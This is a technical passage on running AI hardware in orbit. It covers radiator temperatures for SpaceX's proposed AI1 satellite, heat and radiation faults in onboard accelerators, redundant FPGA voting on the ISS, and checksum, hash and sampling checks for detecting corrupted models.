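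The published figures keep changing. In a May letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) gave a mass of 3,000 kg and an area of 100 m² for the bus and radiator together. In June, TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reported 120 kW of sustained computing, with peaks of 150 kW and up to 110 m² of radiator. In August, *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 2026) reported higher figures of 175 kW and 1,700 square feet (158 m²). In November, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) again gave 110 m². SpaceX says in its application that it plans several versions of the hardware, so none of these figures is final.

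### How hot the radiator would get

On Earth, fans and water carry a computer's heat into its surroundings, but a satellite has no air or water around it. Pumps can move heat from the chips to a radiator, but the heat can leave the radiator only as infrared light. A spacecraft could also boil off a liquid and vent the vapour, but the liquid would run out. A large enough radiator can get rid of the heat. Critics quoted by Engadget say that space traps heat inside objects, and they are partly right, because a vacuum insulates a satellite much as it does a thermos flask.

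The heat that a surface radiates is

$$P = \varepsilon\sigma A T^4$$

where *P* is the power in watts, *A* the radiating area in square metres and *T* the temperature in kelvin. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, *ε*, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and 0.9 is a typical value for a radiator. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, so for the August figures, with one side radiating,

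$$T = \left(\frac{175{,}000}{0.9 \times 5.67 \times 10^{-8} \times 158}\right)^{1/4} \approx 384\ \text{K}$$

or 111 °C. If both sides radiate, the area doubles and the temperature falls to 323 K, or 50 °C. The same calculation for the other figures gives:

| Reported figures | Power | Radiator area | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, sustained | 120 kW | 110 m² | 109 °C | 48 °C |
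| June, peak | 150 kW | 110 m² | 131 °C | 67 °C |
| August | 175 kW | 158 m² | 111 °C | 50 °C |
| August power, November area | 175 kW | 110 m² | 147 °C | 80 °C |

The chips must be hotter than the radiator to shed heat, perhaps by 20 to 40 °C, and many commercial chips shut down at around 100 °C. The design therefore works only if the radiators emit heat from both sides, and Szondy describes them as double-sided. The June and August designs would run at almost the same temperature, which suggests that SpaceX enlarged the radiator along with the computer. The 110 m² reported in November may be the older figure.

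These temperatures leave out absorbed sunlight, heat from the Earth and heat from the satellite's other equipment, so the actual temperatures would be higher. Szondy reports that the radiators would stay edge-on to the Sun, which avoids most direct sunlight. If the August radiator turned to face the Sun and absorbed 20% of the light, it would take in another 43 kW and settle at about 68 °C. An intruder who could turn the satellite, as the Thales team turned OPS-SAT, could therefore heat the computer without tampering with its software.

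Running hot keeps AI1's radiator small. The International Space Station sheds about half as much heat as AI1 would but needs 422 m² of radiator, according to Telepolis.pl's *Serwerownia w kosmosie. Musk odpala projekt AI1* (2026). This design would leave AI1 little room for a fault. TechSpot reports redundant pump loops, but if half the radiator stopped working, the computer would have to halve its power to stay at 50 °C.

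### What heat did to computers in orbit

Li and colleagues measured the effects of heat on BUPT-1, a small satellite orbiting at about 490 km. The satellite carried two Raspberry Pi computers and two Atlas 200 DK AI accelerators, all commercial boards. It recorded its surface temperature every few seconds for about four months. The boards passed their heat to a shared aluminium surface, which had a limit of 30 °C.

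One accelerator at full load took about nine hours to reach that limit. With two running, the surface reached it in about 40 minutes. The operating system stopped the first task after about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator after about 110 minutes.

It may seem odd that doubling the heat cut the time so drastically. A warming object heats up quickly at first and then levels off. If *h* is the rise needed to reach the limit and Δ*T* is the rise at which the temperature would level off, the time to reach the limit is roughly

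$$t = -\tau \ln\left(1 - \frac{h}{\Delta T}\right)$$

where *τ* describes how slowly the object warms. One accelerator seems to have levelled off almost exactly at the limit. Two would then level off at twice the rise, so they would reach the limit after *τ* ln 2. Since that took 40 minutes, *τ* is about 58 minutes. By the same formula, adding just 20% to the heat of one accelerator would cut its running time from nine hours to about one hour and 45 minutes. This estimate ignores the swings in temperature on each orbit, but it shows how sensitive a satellite near its limit is to a little extra work.

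The chips themselves can heat up much faster. Running a small model that handles images and text heated one device from 45 °C to its shutdown temperature of 55 °C in 48 seconds, and a request to analyse a video could take several minutes.

### From a hot chip to a wrong answer

Overheating usually causes delay first, because a hot chip throttles, or lowers its clock speed, to produce less heat. On BUPT-1, throttling lengthened inference by about 10% on some models, which Li and colleagues considered minor compared with the shutdowns. The harm depends on the deadline. If a docking spacecraft needs a new position every second and its network normally takes 0.95 seconds, a 10% delay makes every answer late, and the spacecraft fires its thrusters using old information.

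Throttling also helps prevent timing errors. Between one clock tick and the next, a signal must pass through a chain of transistors so that the chip can store the result. If the ticks are 1,000 picoseconds apart and the slowest signal takes 950, the chip works correctly. Heat often slows the signal, and a slowdown of 6% would make it arrive at 1,007 picoseconds, after the chip has stored the old value. The calculation then continues with a wrong number and no error message. This could happen if a temperature sensor reads too low or an intruder turns off throttling.

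Warm memory also loses charge faster, which can corrupt bits. Ordinary DRAM refreshes each cell about every 64 milliseconds. As a rough rule, the charge lasts half as long for every 10 °C of warming, so a weak cell that holds its charge for 100 milliseconds at 65 °C would hold it for 50 at 75 °C, and could lose its bit before the next refresh. To prevent this, many memory chips refresh twice as often when hot. A lost bit does the same damage as one flipped by radiation, but reloading the weights may not help, because the same weak cell will keep failing until the memory cools.

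The slowest effect is cracking. Materials expand by different amounts as they warm, which strains the soldered joints between a chip and its board. By a common rule of thumb, doubling the temperature swing cuts the number of cycles a joint survives to about a quarter. A cracked joint may connect when cold and fail when hot, so the fault can come and go with the satellite's workload.

AI1 might go through many such cycles. Hively's figure of 98% of the time in sunlight can't hold for the whole constellation, because the SpaceX letter places about 60% of the satellites in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. At 560 km, such a satellite can spend about 36 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. Running 175 kW of computing through that time would take 105 kWh. A battery that used only 30% of its charge each time would weigh about 1.75 tonnes at 200 watt-hours per kilogram,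 more than half of the satellite's stated mass. The computer would probably have to do much less in the shadow, and would then cool and warm again about 5,500 times a year.

The BUPT-1 measurements cover delays and lost tasks, but not whether heat made any answer wrong. Lange and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on satellite models, and 41 of them never mention temperature. The case that heat can cause wrong answers therefore rests mainly on how chips work in general.

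### Inputs that create needless work

Some models take longer on some inputs than on others, and an attacker can exploit this. Published latency attacks on object detectors target the step after the neural network. The network proposes many boxes that might contain an object, often several for the same one. The software drops the boxes with low confidence, then compares the rest in pairs to remove duplicates. With *n* boxes, this can take up to

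$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. Fifty boxes need 1,225. If an altered image makes the network confident in 10,000 false boxes, the number rises to about 50 million. For example, if the network takes 30 milliseconds and each comparison takes 5 nanoseconds, the total rises from 30 to 280 milliseconds. The real slowdown depends on the software and the chip, since a graphics processor can make many comparisons at once.

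An attacker could also target RedNet's early exits by looking for an image that keeps all of its small classifiers uncertain. The attack could do little more than cancel the time saved by the exits, but in the Chaohu-1 tests, one network kept up with the satellite's camera data only because of that saving. Without it, unprocessed images would pile up.

Language models are more exposed to overload attacks because a user can ask for a very long answer, and each extra token takes more computing. CloudScout, by contrast, does the same calculations for every tile, so a strange scene may cause an error but should not slow it down.

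An attack that slows a model down produces more heat if the chip normally rests between images, because the extra work fills the gaps. If the chip is already busy all the time, the extra work only makes other jobs wait. Suppose a chip draws 15 watts when busy and 5 when idle, and spends a tenth of its time on images. Its average draw is 6 watts, and an attack that made each image take ten times as long would raise it to 15. That would matter a great deal on a satellite like BUPT-1, where 20% more heat could end a job hours early.

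An attack that kept a satellite's computer busy could permanently damage its battery, even if every answer the computer gave were correct. Li and colleagues found that the battery on BUPT-1 normally lost about 16% of its charge before recharging, but several days of continuous computing raised this to about 35%, above the design limit of 30%. They estimate that raising the average discharge from 25% to 30% would shorten the battery's life by about a quarter.

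AI1 would be harder to overload in this way because its cooling has to handle heavy computing routinely. Its weak point is the gap between sustained and peak power. In the June design, holding the computer at its 150 kW peak, 30 kW above the sustained level, would raise the radiator from 48 °C to 67 °C. The extra power would at first warm a 3,000 kg satellite by about 1 °C every 90 seconds, assuming that it stores heat about as well as aluminium and the heat spreads evenly. The cooling loop alone would warm faster, but an automatic power limit should have plenty of time to act.

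### Limits, alarms and a simple fallback

The simplest defence is a fixed limit on the work per input. If an object detector keeps only its 300 most confident boxes, it never has to compare more than 44,850 pairs. An attacker could fill those 300 places with false boxes, so that a real ship drops off the list. The software should treat a full list as suspicious and send the image to the ground. For a language model, the equivalent limit is a maximum answer length.

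The limit should also cover work resumed after a shutdown, so that each request has a total budget for time and energy. Li and colleagues built a program called Rover that saves a model's progress so that it can resume after the satellite has cut the power and the device has cooled. In orbit, Rover completed most requests, while the ordinary version completed none. But Rover would also resume an attacker's request after every shutdown.

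A power cap protects the satellite whatever the cause of the extra work. Li and colleagues recommend acting before the temperature reaches its limit, using forecasts of sunlight and shadow to decide when to delay a job, lower the clock speed or switch to a smaller model. They also want software to reserve energy for critical systems. The cap should be in hardware or in the bus, where an intruder on the payload computer cannot raise it. A cap delays results, which is usually tolerable when filtering images but may not be during docking.

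Temperature alarms are more useful if they also trigger a check of the results. When a chip gets unusually hot, the satellite could run the model on a test image stored with its correct output. If the model's answer is wrong, the satellite should flag everything the model has produced since the last successful test as suspect. An image filter could also stop deleting images until the chip cools. One test image would miss many errors, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model is working correctly.

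A spacecraft that depends on a model for control also needs a fallback for when the model's output doesn't arrive in time. A simple fallback controller could stop the approach and back away along a path known to be clear, using ordinary calculations and a separate distance sensor. It should run on its own processor, with its own power reserve and path to a radiator. On BUPT-1, two accelerators that shared one surface overheated together, and a fallback on that surface might have failed with them.

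An attacker could trigger the fallback, as with the docking alarm, so operators still need to find the cause. For a cloud filter, the fallback is to keep every image, which gives up the bandwidth savings but loses no images unless storage fills up.

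## Redundant processors on the International Space Station

Redundancy aims to keep a satellite's main computer working through a fault, whereas a fallback controller takes over after the main computer has failed. A redundant computer runs the same program on several copies of the hardware and takes a vote. *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory* (Austin, Major et al., 2025) describes a computer with four voting processors that flew on the International Space Station for 13 months.

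One circuit board in the experiment ran a simple counter. Another ran a C program that checked the first board's outputs for faults, estimated its power use and tracked its recoveries. Stottler Henke, which wrote the program, describes it as AI for fault detection and diagnosis, but the experiment did not test a neural network. The flight provides evidence about redundant hardware, and other tests are needed to determine how far its results apply to AI accelerators.

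### Four processors on one chip

The computer, called RadPC, was designed at Montana State University around a commercial FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits engineers can define after manufacture. The team used it to build four identical processors, or cores. At set points in the program the cores pause, and a voter compares their outputs:

- If all four agree, the program continues.
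- If three agree, the computer accepts their answer and rebuilds the fourth core. It does the same if two agree and the other two differ both from them and from each other.
- In any other case, the computer reloads the whole FPGA and the program starts again.

To rebuild a core, a separate microcontroller fetches a clean copy of the core's design from flash memory. The voter's memory scrubber then compares the data in all four cores and overwrites any that differs from the majority.

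### How a bit flip rewires an FPGA

An ordinary processor has circuits fixed in silicon, so a bit flip changes only its data or instructions. In an FPGA, the bits of a configuration memory specify what each small block of logic computes and which wires connect the blocks, so a flip in that memory changes the circuit itself.

For example, a block that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 stores the answers 0, 0, 0, 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a particle flips the first answer, the block also outputs 1 when both inputs are 0. Other bits control the wiring. Wilson, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fault Tolerance for FPGA SoCs through Post-Radiation Design Analysis*, traced 88 failures of another FPGA-based processor to its wiring. In 48 cases a flip had broken a connection, and in the other 40 it had joined two signals that should have been separate.

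Restarting the program does not help, because it would run on the same damaged circuit. The voter is also built from configurable logic, so a flipped bit can alter the circuit that is supposed to catch errors. RadPC therefore has a second scrubber, which continuously checks the configuration memory against error-correcting codes. This scrubber takes 23 milliseconds on average to find and repair a single flipped bit.

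### Faults in orbit

The team flew two identical payloads, each with two RadPC boards. The first spent five months on the station from December 2021. The second arrived in February 2022 (the study gives 2023, apparently a misprint). A standard model of space radiation predicted about 46 flips a day in each chip's configuration memory when the Sun was quiet. About nine of those would hit bits that the design used, and three or four would cause a fault in a core.

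The flight data cannot confirm this prediction. The boards tested their scrubbers by flipping one of their own configuration bits every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and the software did not record where each repair took place, so a natural flip would have been hard to pick out. Austin (2023), in *Fault Injection System for FPGA-Based Space Computers*, adds that a bug overwrote every second week of flight data.

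The surviving data include six faults on one board that the scrubber detected but could not repair. They did not affect the board's operation, and the next power cycle cleared them. Radiation is the likely cause, since the bit flips injected on the board as tests never caused a fault that the scrubber could not repair. The team could not reproduce the faults on the ground and suspects that they occurred in areas of memory where the test tool cannot inject flips.

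Another possibility is that a single particle flipped several nearby bits. Detemmerman (2019) studied a particle-physics experiment's scrubber, which cannot repair a frame (a block of configuration memory) if more than one bit in it is wrong.

### Three cores against one

The most revealing fault affected several cores. In the flight data, the computer repeatedly rebuilt core 0 without clearing the fault. This can happen when three cores give, or appear to give, the same wrong answer. The voter treats them as the majority, so the computer rebuilds the one good core. That core's answer then differs from theirs again, and the loop continues until the whole FPGA is reloaded.

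Austin and colleagues suggest that a particle may have disturbed the voter directly, or may have flipped a configuration bit and changed the circuit. To investigate, they injected 2,213,130 single flips into the configuration memory of an identical computer on the ground. Only 2.25% caused a detectable fault, and the computer recovered from all of them. The worst of these disturbed two cores at once, which left no majority and forced a restart.

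The team then switched off the scrubber between injections so that flips would accumulate. More than half of about 1.1 million injections caused errors. One corrupted the signals that the voter received from three cores and produced the same loop that had occurred in orbit.

This result makes the configuration memory a plausible cause but does not prove it was the cause. In orbit the scrubber was on and should have repaired a single flip almost at once. A fault in the configuration memory would have had to be one that the scrubber could not repair, or one that left wrong data behind after the repair. The single-flip tests could also have missed a critical bit, because 2.2 million injections can cover at most 15% of the chip's 14.7 million configuration bits. Austin suggests reloading the whole FPGA if the same core keeps failing.

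### How a shared voter limits the gain

The usual form of redundancy has three copies. If each works with probability *r* and they fail independently, the vote is right when all three work, which has probability *r*³, or when exactly two do, which has probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*). Adding these gives

$$R = 3r^2 - 2r^3$$

For *r* = 0.99, this is 2.9403 − 1.9406, or about 0.9997, so the chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.03%. Below *r* = 0.5, the vote is less reliable than a single copy, so repairs have to happen as fast as the damage does.

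Everything also depends on the voter. If it works with probability *v*, the whole system's reliability is

$$R_{system} = v\,(3r^2 - 2r^3)$$

With a voter reliability of *v* = 0.999, the system's reliability is about 0.9987, so its chance of failure is about 0.13%. The voter reduces the improvement over a single processor from 34-fold to less than eightfold. Even with perfect processors, the chance of failure could not fall below 0.1%. If the voter were only as reliable as one processor, at 0.99, the system would be slightly less reliable than a single processor without a voter.

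Wilson and colleagues at Brigham Young University measured this effect by placing a processor running Linux in a neutron beam. Using three copies of its logic increased the average time between failures by a factor of 14.7. The improvement had been a factor of 25.6 for a simpler processor without Linux or external memory, and 367 for a very simple circuit.

The interface to external memory caused 91 of the 119 failures traced in the triplicated Linux design, and the clock signal caused 22. The failures came from the beam test and from injected faults. The interface used pins that the design had not copied. The designers had made three copies of the clock, but the chip maker's design software had merged them into one to save space. Restoring the copies and shortening the shared wires raised the gain to 22.8.

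### Power, mass and speed

Three copies use roughly three times the hardware, plus the voters. Wilson and colleagues' design used three times as much of most resources and 4.1 times as many small logic blocks, and its maximum clock speed fell by 18%. Particles are also more likely to hit the larger circuit.

Power use rises with the number of copies. A RadPC board draws only about half a watt with all four cores, so the extra cores were easy to power. Running CloudScout on three of its 1.8-watt chips would take 5.4 watts. A satellite like AI1 would already run close to its power and cooling limits, so running three copies of every calculation would cut its useful computing to a third.

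The added mass depends on where the copies are. Four cores on one FPGA add almost no mass if the chip has room, but they share its clock, power supply and pins. Separate computers share less but add the mass of extra boards, wiring, battery and radiator. Stottler Henke says RadPC could replace a hardened processor costing about $200,000 with a $100 FPGA of equivalent processing power, but this is the company's own claim and compares only chip prices.

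Voting also takes time. RadPC's cores wait for one another at every checkpoint, and they all stop while the computer rebuilds one. The programmers had to turn off the compiler's optimisations because these removed the checkpoints.

Running two copies and comparing their results takes fewer resources. A mismatch shows that one is wrong but not which, so the satellite has to repeat the calculation. That would suit an image filter, which can keep the image if the copies still disagree, but a docking spacecraft may not have time to repeat the calculation.

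### ECC, scrubbing and partial copies

Error-correcting code (ECC) needs far less extra storage than full copies, but it protects only stored data. A common version adds eight bits to every 64, an overhead of 12.5%, compared with 200% for two extra copies.

Scrubbing prevents flips from accumulating. RadPC's scrubber needs at most 150 milliseconds to correct a flip. At the predicted rate of 46 flips a day, the chance that a second particle strikes the chip within that time is about 1 in 12,600. A single event that flips several bits is the greater danger because it can defeat both ECC and triple copies. *Identifying Radiation Induced Micro SEFIs in SRAM FPGAs* (2024) examines such events.

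The circuit also stays wrong for a short time before a scrubber repairs it. In notes on a design for AMD's Versal chip, Open Research Institute therefore combines scrubbing with three copies of only the critical logic. A vote among the copies hides an error until the scrubber repairs it.

Partial copying is more attractive for neural networks because many faults barely affect their answers. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) tested an accelerator that Xilinx (now part of AMD) supplies for its FPGAs. ECC considerably protected the processor's caches, leaving the accelerator's configurable logic as the weakest part. Even there, only a small share of upsets changed a classification. For a space version of this accelerator, described by Vidmar (2021), Xilinx made the model more tolerant by injecting faults during training instead of triplicating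 the accelerator. RedNet also changes the network instead of copying the hardware.

Suppose one layer does 10% of a network's calculations but accounts for 60% of its failures. Running that layer three times adds 20% more work and removes at most 60% of the failures, a 2.5-fold reduction. Running three full copies of the network adds 200% more work but could reduce failures much further, provided the parts they share work correctly. The right layer is hard to find because the most sensitive layers vary with the network and number format.

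Copying layers also does not protect what the copies share. Three runs that read the same damaged weights would give the same wrong result. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) cites a test in which a Jetson computer kept giving wrong outputs when its main memory was in the beam.

### Object detection on the Versal chip

The closest test of these ideas on a satellite task is Brown's (2026) Brigham Young University thesis, *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*. Brown trained several sizes of YOLO, a widely used object detector, to find aeroplanes in satellite images and ran them on AMD's Versal, which combines processors with configurable logic and also comes in a space-grade version.

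Brown flipped random bits in the configuration memory while the detector ran on AMD's ready-made accelerator. Depending on the accelerator's settings and the size of the model, up to 9% of flips caused a hang or a silent error. He also built a version of YOLO directly in the configurable logic. Random flips affected that design 2.55% of the time, and triple copies reduced this to between 0.5% and 0.6%.

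Like the results of the weight-flip tests, these percentages are not failure rates. They also do not show that the custom design was inherently tougher, because random flips are less likely to hit a circuit that occupies less of the chip. The gain from triple copies is small compared with the factor of about 15 that Wilson and colleagues found by the same method for their first Linux design, and shared parts may again be the reason.

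*Radiation Effects on the AMD Versal Running an Automatic Modulation Classification Model* (Howe, 2026) reports a similar result for a network that identifies types of radio signal. On the ready-made accelerator, 8.05% of injected faults caused a failure. In a proton beam, silent errors were about 19 times as common as errors that the system detected but could not recover from. A satellite that restarted this accelerator only when it hung would therefore miss most failures.

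Copying the processor cores would still leave the networks that connect the chip's parts vulnerable. Smith (2026), in *Radiation Testing and Failure Analysis of a Complex Heterogeneous SoC*, put the Versal through nine radiation tests and found that these networks were a primary source of processor failures, more so than faults inside the processors. In the beam tests, the Linux processor's failures also came mostly from shared connections.

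A system that recovers from faults faster can need fewer redundant copies. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects faults with a checksum on each matrix multiplication. It then reloads only the accelerator, while the processor keeps the correct results it already has. Compared with reloading the whole chip, this cut recovery time by a factor of up to 900 on one board and 1,400 on another.

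### Identical copies and deliberate attacks

The formula for triple copies assumes the copies fail independently. An adversarial input, or a tampered model loaded onto every copy, breaks that assumption, because all the copies calculate the same wrong answer and the vote is unanimous. A painted pattern that fools one cloud detector would fool three copies of it in the same scenes.

Scrubbing can even help an attacker who has altered the clean copy in flash memory, because each repair reinstalls the altered version. Voting helps only if the attacker changes a minority of the copies, for example by flipping bits in one copy's memory.

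Three different networks would usually be harder to fool at the same time, though some adversarial patches transfer well between models. The operator would also have to train and test all three, and the networks would sometimes give different results for ordinary images.

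## Checking a running model: from checksums on EO-1 to attestation

A satellite can run one copy of a model and check it against a known value, such as the total that a calculation should give or a fingerprint of the approved weights, instead of taking a vote among several copies. In 2009, JPL engineers tried this for a type of classifier then in use on EO-1, a NASA Earth-observation satellite.

### Fault detection for EO-1's classifiers

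EO-1 used support vector machines (SVMs) to label the pixels in its images. An SVM compares a new item *x* with stored examples, called support vectors, and adds up the similarities:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j}\alpha_j y_j K(x,z_j)+b\Big)$$

Here $z_j$ is a stored example, $y_j$ is its label (+1 or −1) and $\alpha_j$ is its importance. *K* measures how similar its two inputs are, and *b* is a constant. Most of the computation is for the *K* values, which require a large matrix multiplication and often an exponential for each value.

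Granat, Wagstaff and colleagues protected both steps in *Simulating and Detecting Radiation-Induced Errors for Onboard Machine Learning* (2009). For the multiplication, their program calculates the same totals in two ways and raises an alarm if they differ. For the exponentials, it multiplies the results together and compares the product with the exponential of the summed inputs, since $e^a \times e^b = e^{a+b}$.

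BITFLIPS, a simulator written to test the checks, runs an ordinary program and can flip bits between one instruction and the next. The user sets the rate and chooses which variables to expose. About 60% of the simulated strikes flip one bit, and 30% flip two.

A companion paper, *Fault-Detecting Machine Learning Methods* by Wagstaff, Bornstein and colleagues, added learned invariants, which are properties that hold whenever the program runs correctly. A tool called Daikon inferred rules such as "every value in this matrix lies between −1 and +1", and any value outside that range counted as an error.

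| Study | Calculation | Errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granat and colleagues | Classifying letters, multiplication | 70% | 0% |
| Granat and colleagues | Classifying letters, multiplication, tighter tolerance | 90% | 58% |
| Granat and colleagues | Classifying letters, exponentials, tighter tolerance | 90% | 90% |
| Wagstaff and colleagues | Estimating ice in the Martian atmosphere, multiplication | 74% | 10% |
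| Wagstaff and colleagues | Estimating ice in the Martian atmosphere, exponentials | 70% | 63% |
| Wagstaff and colleagues | Classification, checksums only | 72% | 88% |
| Wagstaff and colleagues | Classification, checksums and invariants | 100% | 45% |

A program that raised alarms at random 88% of the time would catch 88% of the errors, so the checksums alone did worse than chance in the classification test. The invariants made a large difference in that test but none in the Martian task.

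The false alarm rates are inflated, at least in the letter tests, because they include alarms that correctly detected harmless bit flips. Every trial contained flipped bits, but Granat and colleagues counted an alarm as false if the SVM's final output was still correct.

The stated rate of flips also doesn't fit the trials. At 5 × 10⁻⁹ strikes per kilobyte per second, the roughly 100 kB of data in a letter trial would be struck about once every three weeks, yet every trial had strikes. The simulator's time unit is probably not a second of flight. The results are useful for judging how well the checks catch errors, but not for estimating how often errors would happen.

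Neither paper reports how much the checks slowed the program, but counting the arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Comparing 100 letters, each described by 16 numbers, with 100 support vectors takes 160,000 multiplications. The check adds about 11,600 steps, or 7%, if the program sums the support vectors in advance. For the Martian data, which has eight numbers per item, it adds nearly 14%.

There is no sign that the protected version ever flew. EO-1 ran ordinary SVMs, the tests took place on the ground, and both papers left recomputation after an error to future work.

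### How a checksum catches a wrong product

The general technique is algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), and it works for any matrix multiplication *C* = *AB*. Each entry of *C* is a sum of products, so adding up column *j* of *C* gives

$$\sum_i c_{ij}=\sum_i\sum_k a_{ik}b_{kj}=\sum_k\Big(\sum_i a_{ik}\Big)b_{kj}$$

The bracket on the right is the sum of column *k* of *A*. The column sums of *C* must therefore equal the column sums of *A* multiplied by *B*. For example:

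$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by *B* gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which match the column sums of *C*. If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 58, the second column adds up to 80 and the check fails. A similar check on the rows shows that the second row is also 8 too high, so the computer can locate the faulty entry and correct it.

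Now suppose that the flip hits *A* instead and turns its 4 into 12 before the computer adds up the columns. The product becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\99&114\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the damaged *A* add up to 4 and 14, and multiplying (4, 14) by *B* gives 118 and 136. These match the column sums of the wrong product, so the check passes. The original sums of 4 and 6 would have given 62 and 72, and the check would have caught the error.

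In a neural network, *A* can hold a layer's weights and *B* the layer's inputs. Engineers can add up the weights on the ground and upload the sums with the model, so the reference comes from a clean copy. An error already in *B*, such as a damaged pixel or an altered image, still passes the check because it affects both sides of the comparison equally. The check also doesn't cover steps between multiplications, such as ReLU.

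In a convolutional layer, the check acts like one more filter whose weights are the sums of the other filters' weights. A layer with 64 filters needs about 2% more arithmetic, while one with eight filters needs at least 12.5% more. The check may therefore add proportionally more arithmetic to the small networks that suit satellites.

### Rounding and the errors it hides

With whole numbers, the two totals match exactly unless something has gone wrong, so ABFT suits 8-bit networks well. Computers round floating-point numbers, so the totals differ slightly even on healthy hardware, and the check needs a tolerance. Loosening the tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

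The traditional tolerance comes from a mathematical limit on rounding error. The limit is valid only if *nu* is at most 0.01, where *n* is the number of products in each sum and *u* is the relative size of a rounding step. For *n* = 4,096, the limit is valid with 32-bit numbers, where *nu* is about 0.0005, but not with 16-bit bfloat16, where *nu* is about 32.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding instead. After 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia T4, Khosla used the largest differences to estimate a tolerance that should give one false alarm in a million multiplications. The next step was to flip single bits in the results:

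| Bit flipped | Flips detected |
|---|---|
| Upper exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| Lower exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Sign bit | 156 of 200 |
| Upper mantissa bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

The check caught 76% of exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla set before collecting any data. Flipping four of the lowest mantissa bits at once made no difference, because the change was still smaller than ordinary rounding. A check also has to look separately for infinite or not-a-number results. Khosla's analysis at first mishandled these and understated detection by up to 14 percentage points.

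The tests covered one graphics card and random matrices, with flips only in the finished product, so real faults may differ. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Khosla detected every case with four flips in the upper exponent bits, so the single-flip detection rates could be too low for real faults. But tests on faulty hardware suggest they could be too high. Khosla cites Ma, Pei and colleagues, who ran a 32-bit checksum on 15 data-centre machines with silent errors and caught only one, apparently because the real errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

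Errors that small would rarely change a cloud filter's decision, though a faulty chip could repeat them throughout a training run.

Khosla gives no measured slowdown either. For matrices of this size the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic, but it also has to read the matrices again and add them up in 64-bit precision, so the real slowdown would be larger. Even with the low rate of false alarms, a network that uses 50 such multiplications for each image and processes 20,000 images a day would have about one false alarm a day.

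### Hashes, test inputs, output monitors and ground copies

Other checks look at the stored model or at its answers instead of the arithmetic.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Any accidental change in the copy it reads | Faults in calculations, caches or code | Reading the whole model |
| Test input with a known answer | Lasting faults that affect that input | One-off errors and damage elsewhere in the network | One extra inference |
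| Output monitor | Implausible answers, whatever the cause | Wrong answers that look plausible | Very little computing |
| Comparison with a ground copy | Wrong answers in the sample | Flaws that both copies share | Bandwidth and delay |

A hash is the kind of fingerprint that also protects signed updates. At 100 MB a second, hashing CloudScout's 2.1 MB would take about 20 milliseconds. The satellite has to hash the copy that the chip uses, which can be difficult. If a small network stays in the Myriad 2's caches, as Dunne suspects, a hash of main memory would miss any bit flips in the caches. *ESupNNet* (2026) proposes a supervising neural network to detect errors in stored parameters, but a hash is simpler where the computer can read the weights directly.

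Running a test input checks the chip as well as the weights. The satellite should compare the exact output and not just the label, because most bit flips change the output too little to turn "clear" into "cloudy". Switching between several test images checks more of the network. A test every ten minutes would use about 0.05% of CloudScout's time, but it would miss almost every particle strike that spoils only a single calculation.

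An output monitor can use simple limits, like the one on a docking spacecraft's distance estimates, or track averages. If a cloud filter normally rejects 60% of its tiles and then rejects 95% over several orbits, the operator should look at some of the rejected tiles. Neither method would detect a single clear tile that the filter wrongly deleted.

When a model controls something, the monitor can check each decision before the satellite acts on it. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (2020) describes a small program that accepts or rejects a sequence of commands. Its small size makes it realistic to prove the program correct, which would be much harder for the planning software that produces the commands. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) proposes similar checks on AI decisions. One of its examples is a scheduler that miscalculates the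 power budget and drains the battery too far while the satellite is in shadow.

A ground copy is the most thorough check on individual answers, but the satellite has to send down the inputs. Operators can limit this to a random sample. If the model gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among *n* samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the onboard model's decisions differ from those of a copy on the ground, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The comparison would expose bit flips and tampering on board, but a painted pattern or a backdoor would cause the same error in both copies, so someone also has to look at the images.

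The satellite should choose the sample images without using the model, which may otherwise discard evidence of its own mistakes. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) presents a design built around this problem. The satellite keeps a stream of samples chosen without the model, and a new version of the model must pass verification before it can control what the satellite discards. In a test on disaster images with 10% of the normal downlink, the design delivered 14.3% more critical observations than a simpler rule-based system. The test mainly concerned models that become less accurate as conditions change, but the same samples would also help reveal radiation damage.

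### How often to check

The best interval depends on how quickly flips arrive. At Jason-2's rate, a 40 MB program suffers about 150 flips a day, so a check every ten minutes leaves an average of

$$150\times\frac{10}{1{,}440}\approx 1.04$$

new flips per interval. A flip waits five minutes on average before the check finds it, so at a typical moment about half a flip is present. Checking once an hour would leave about six new flips per interval and three at a typical moment.

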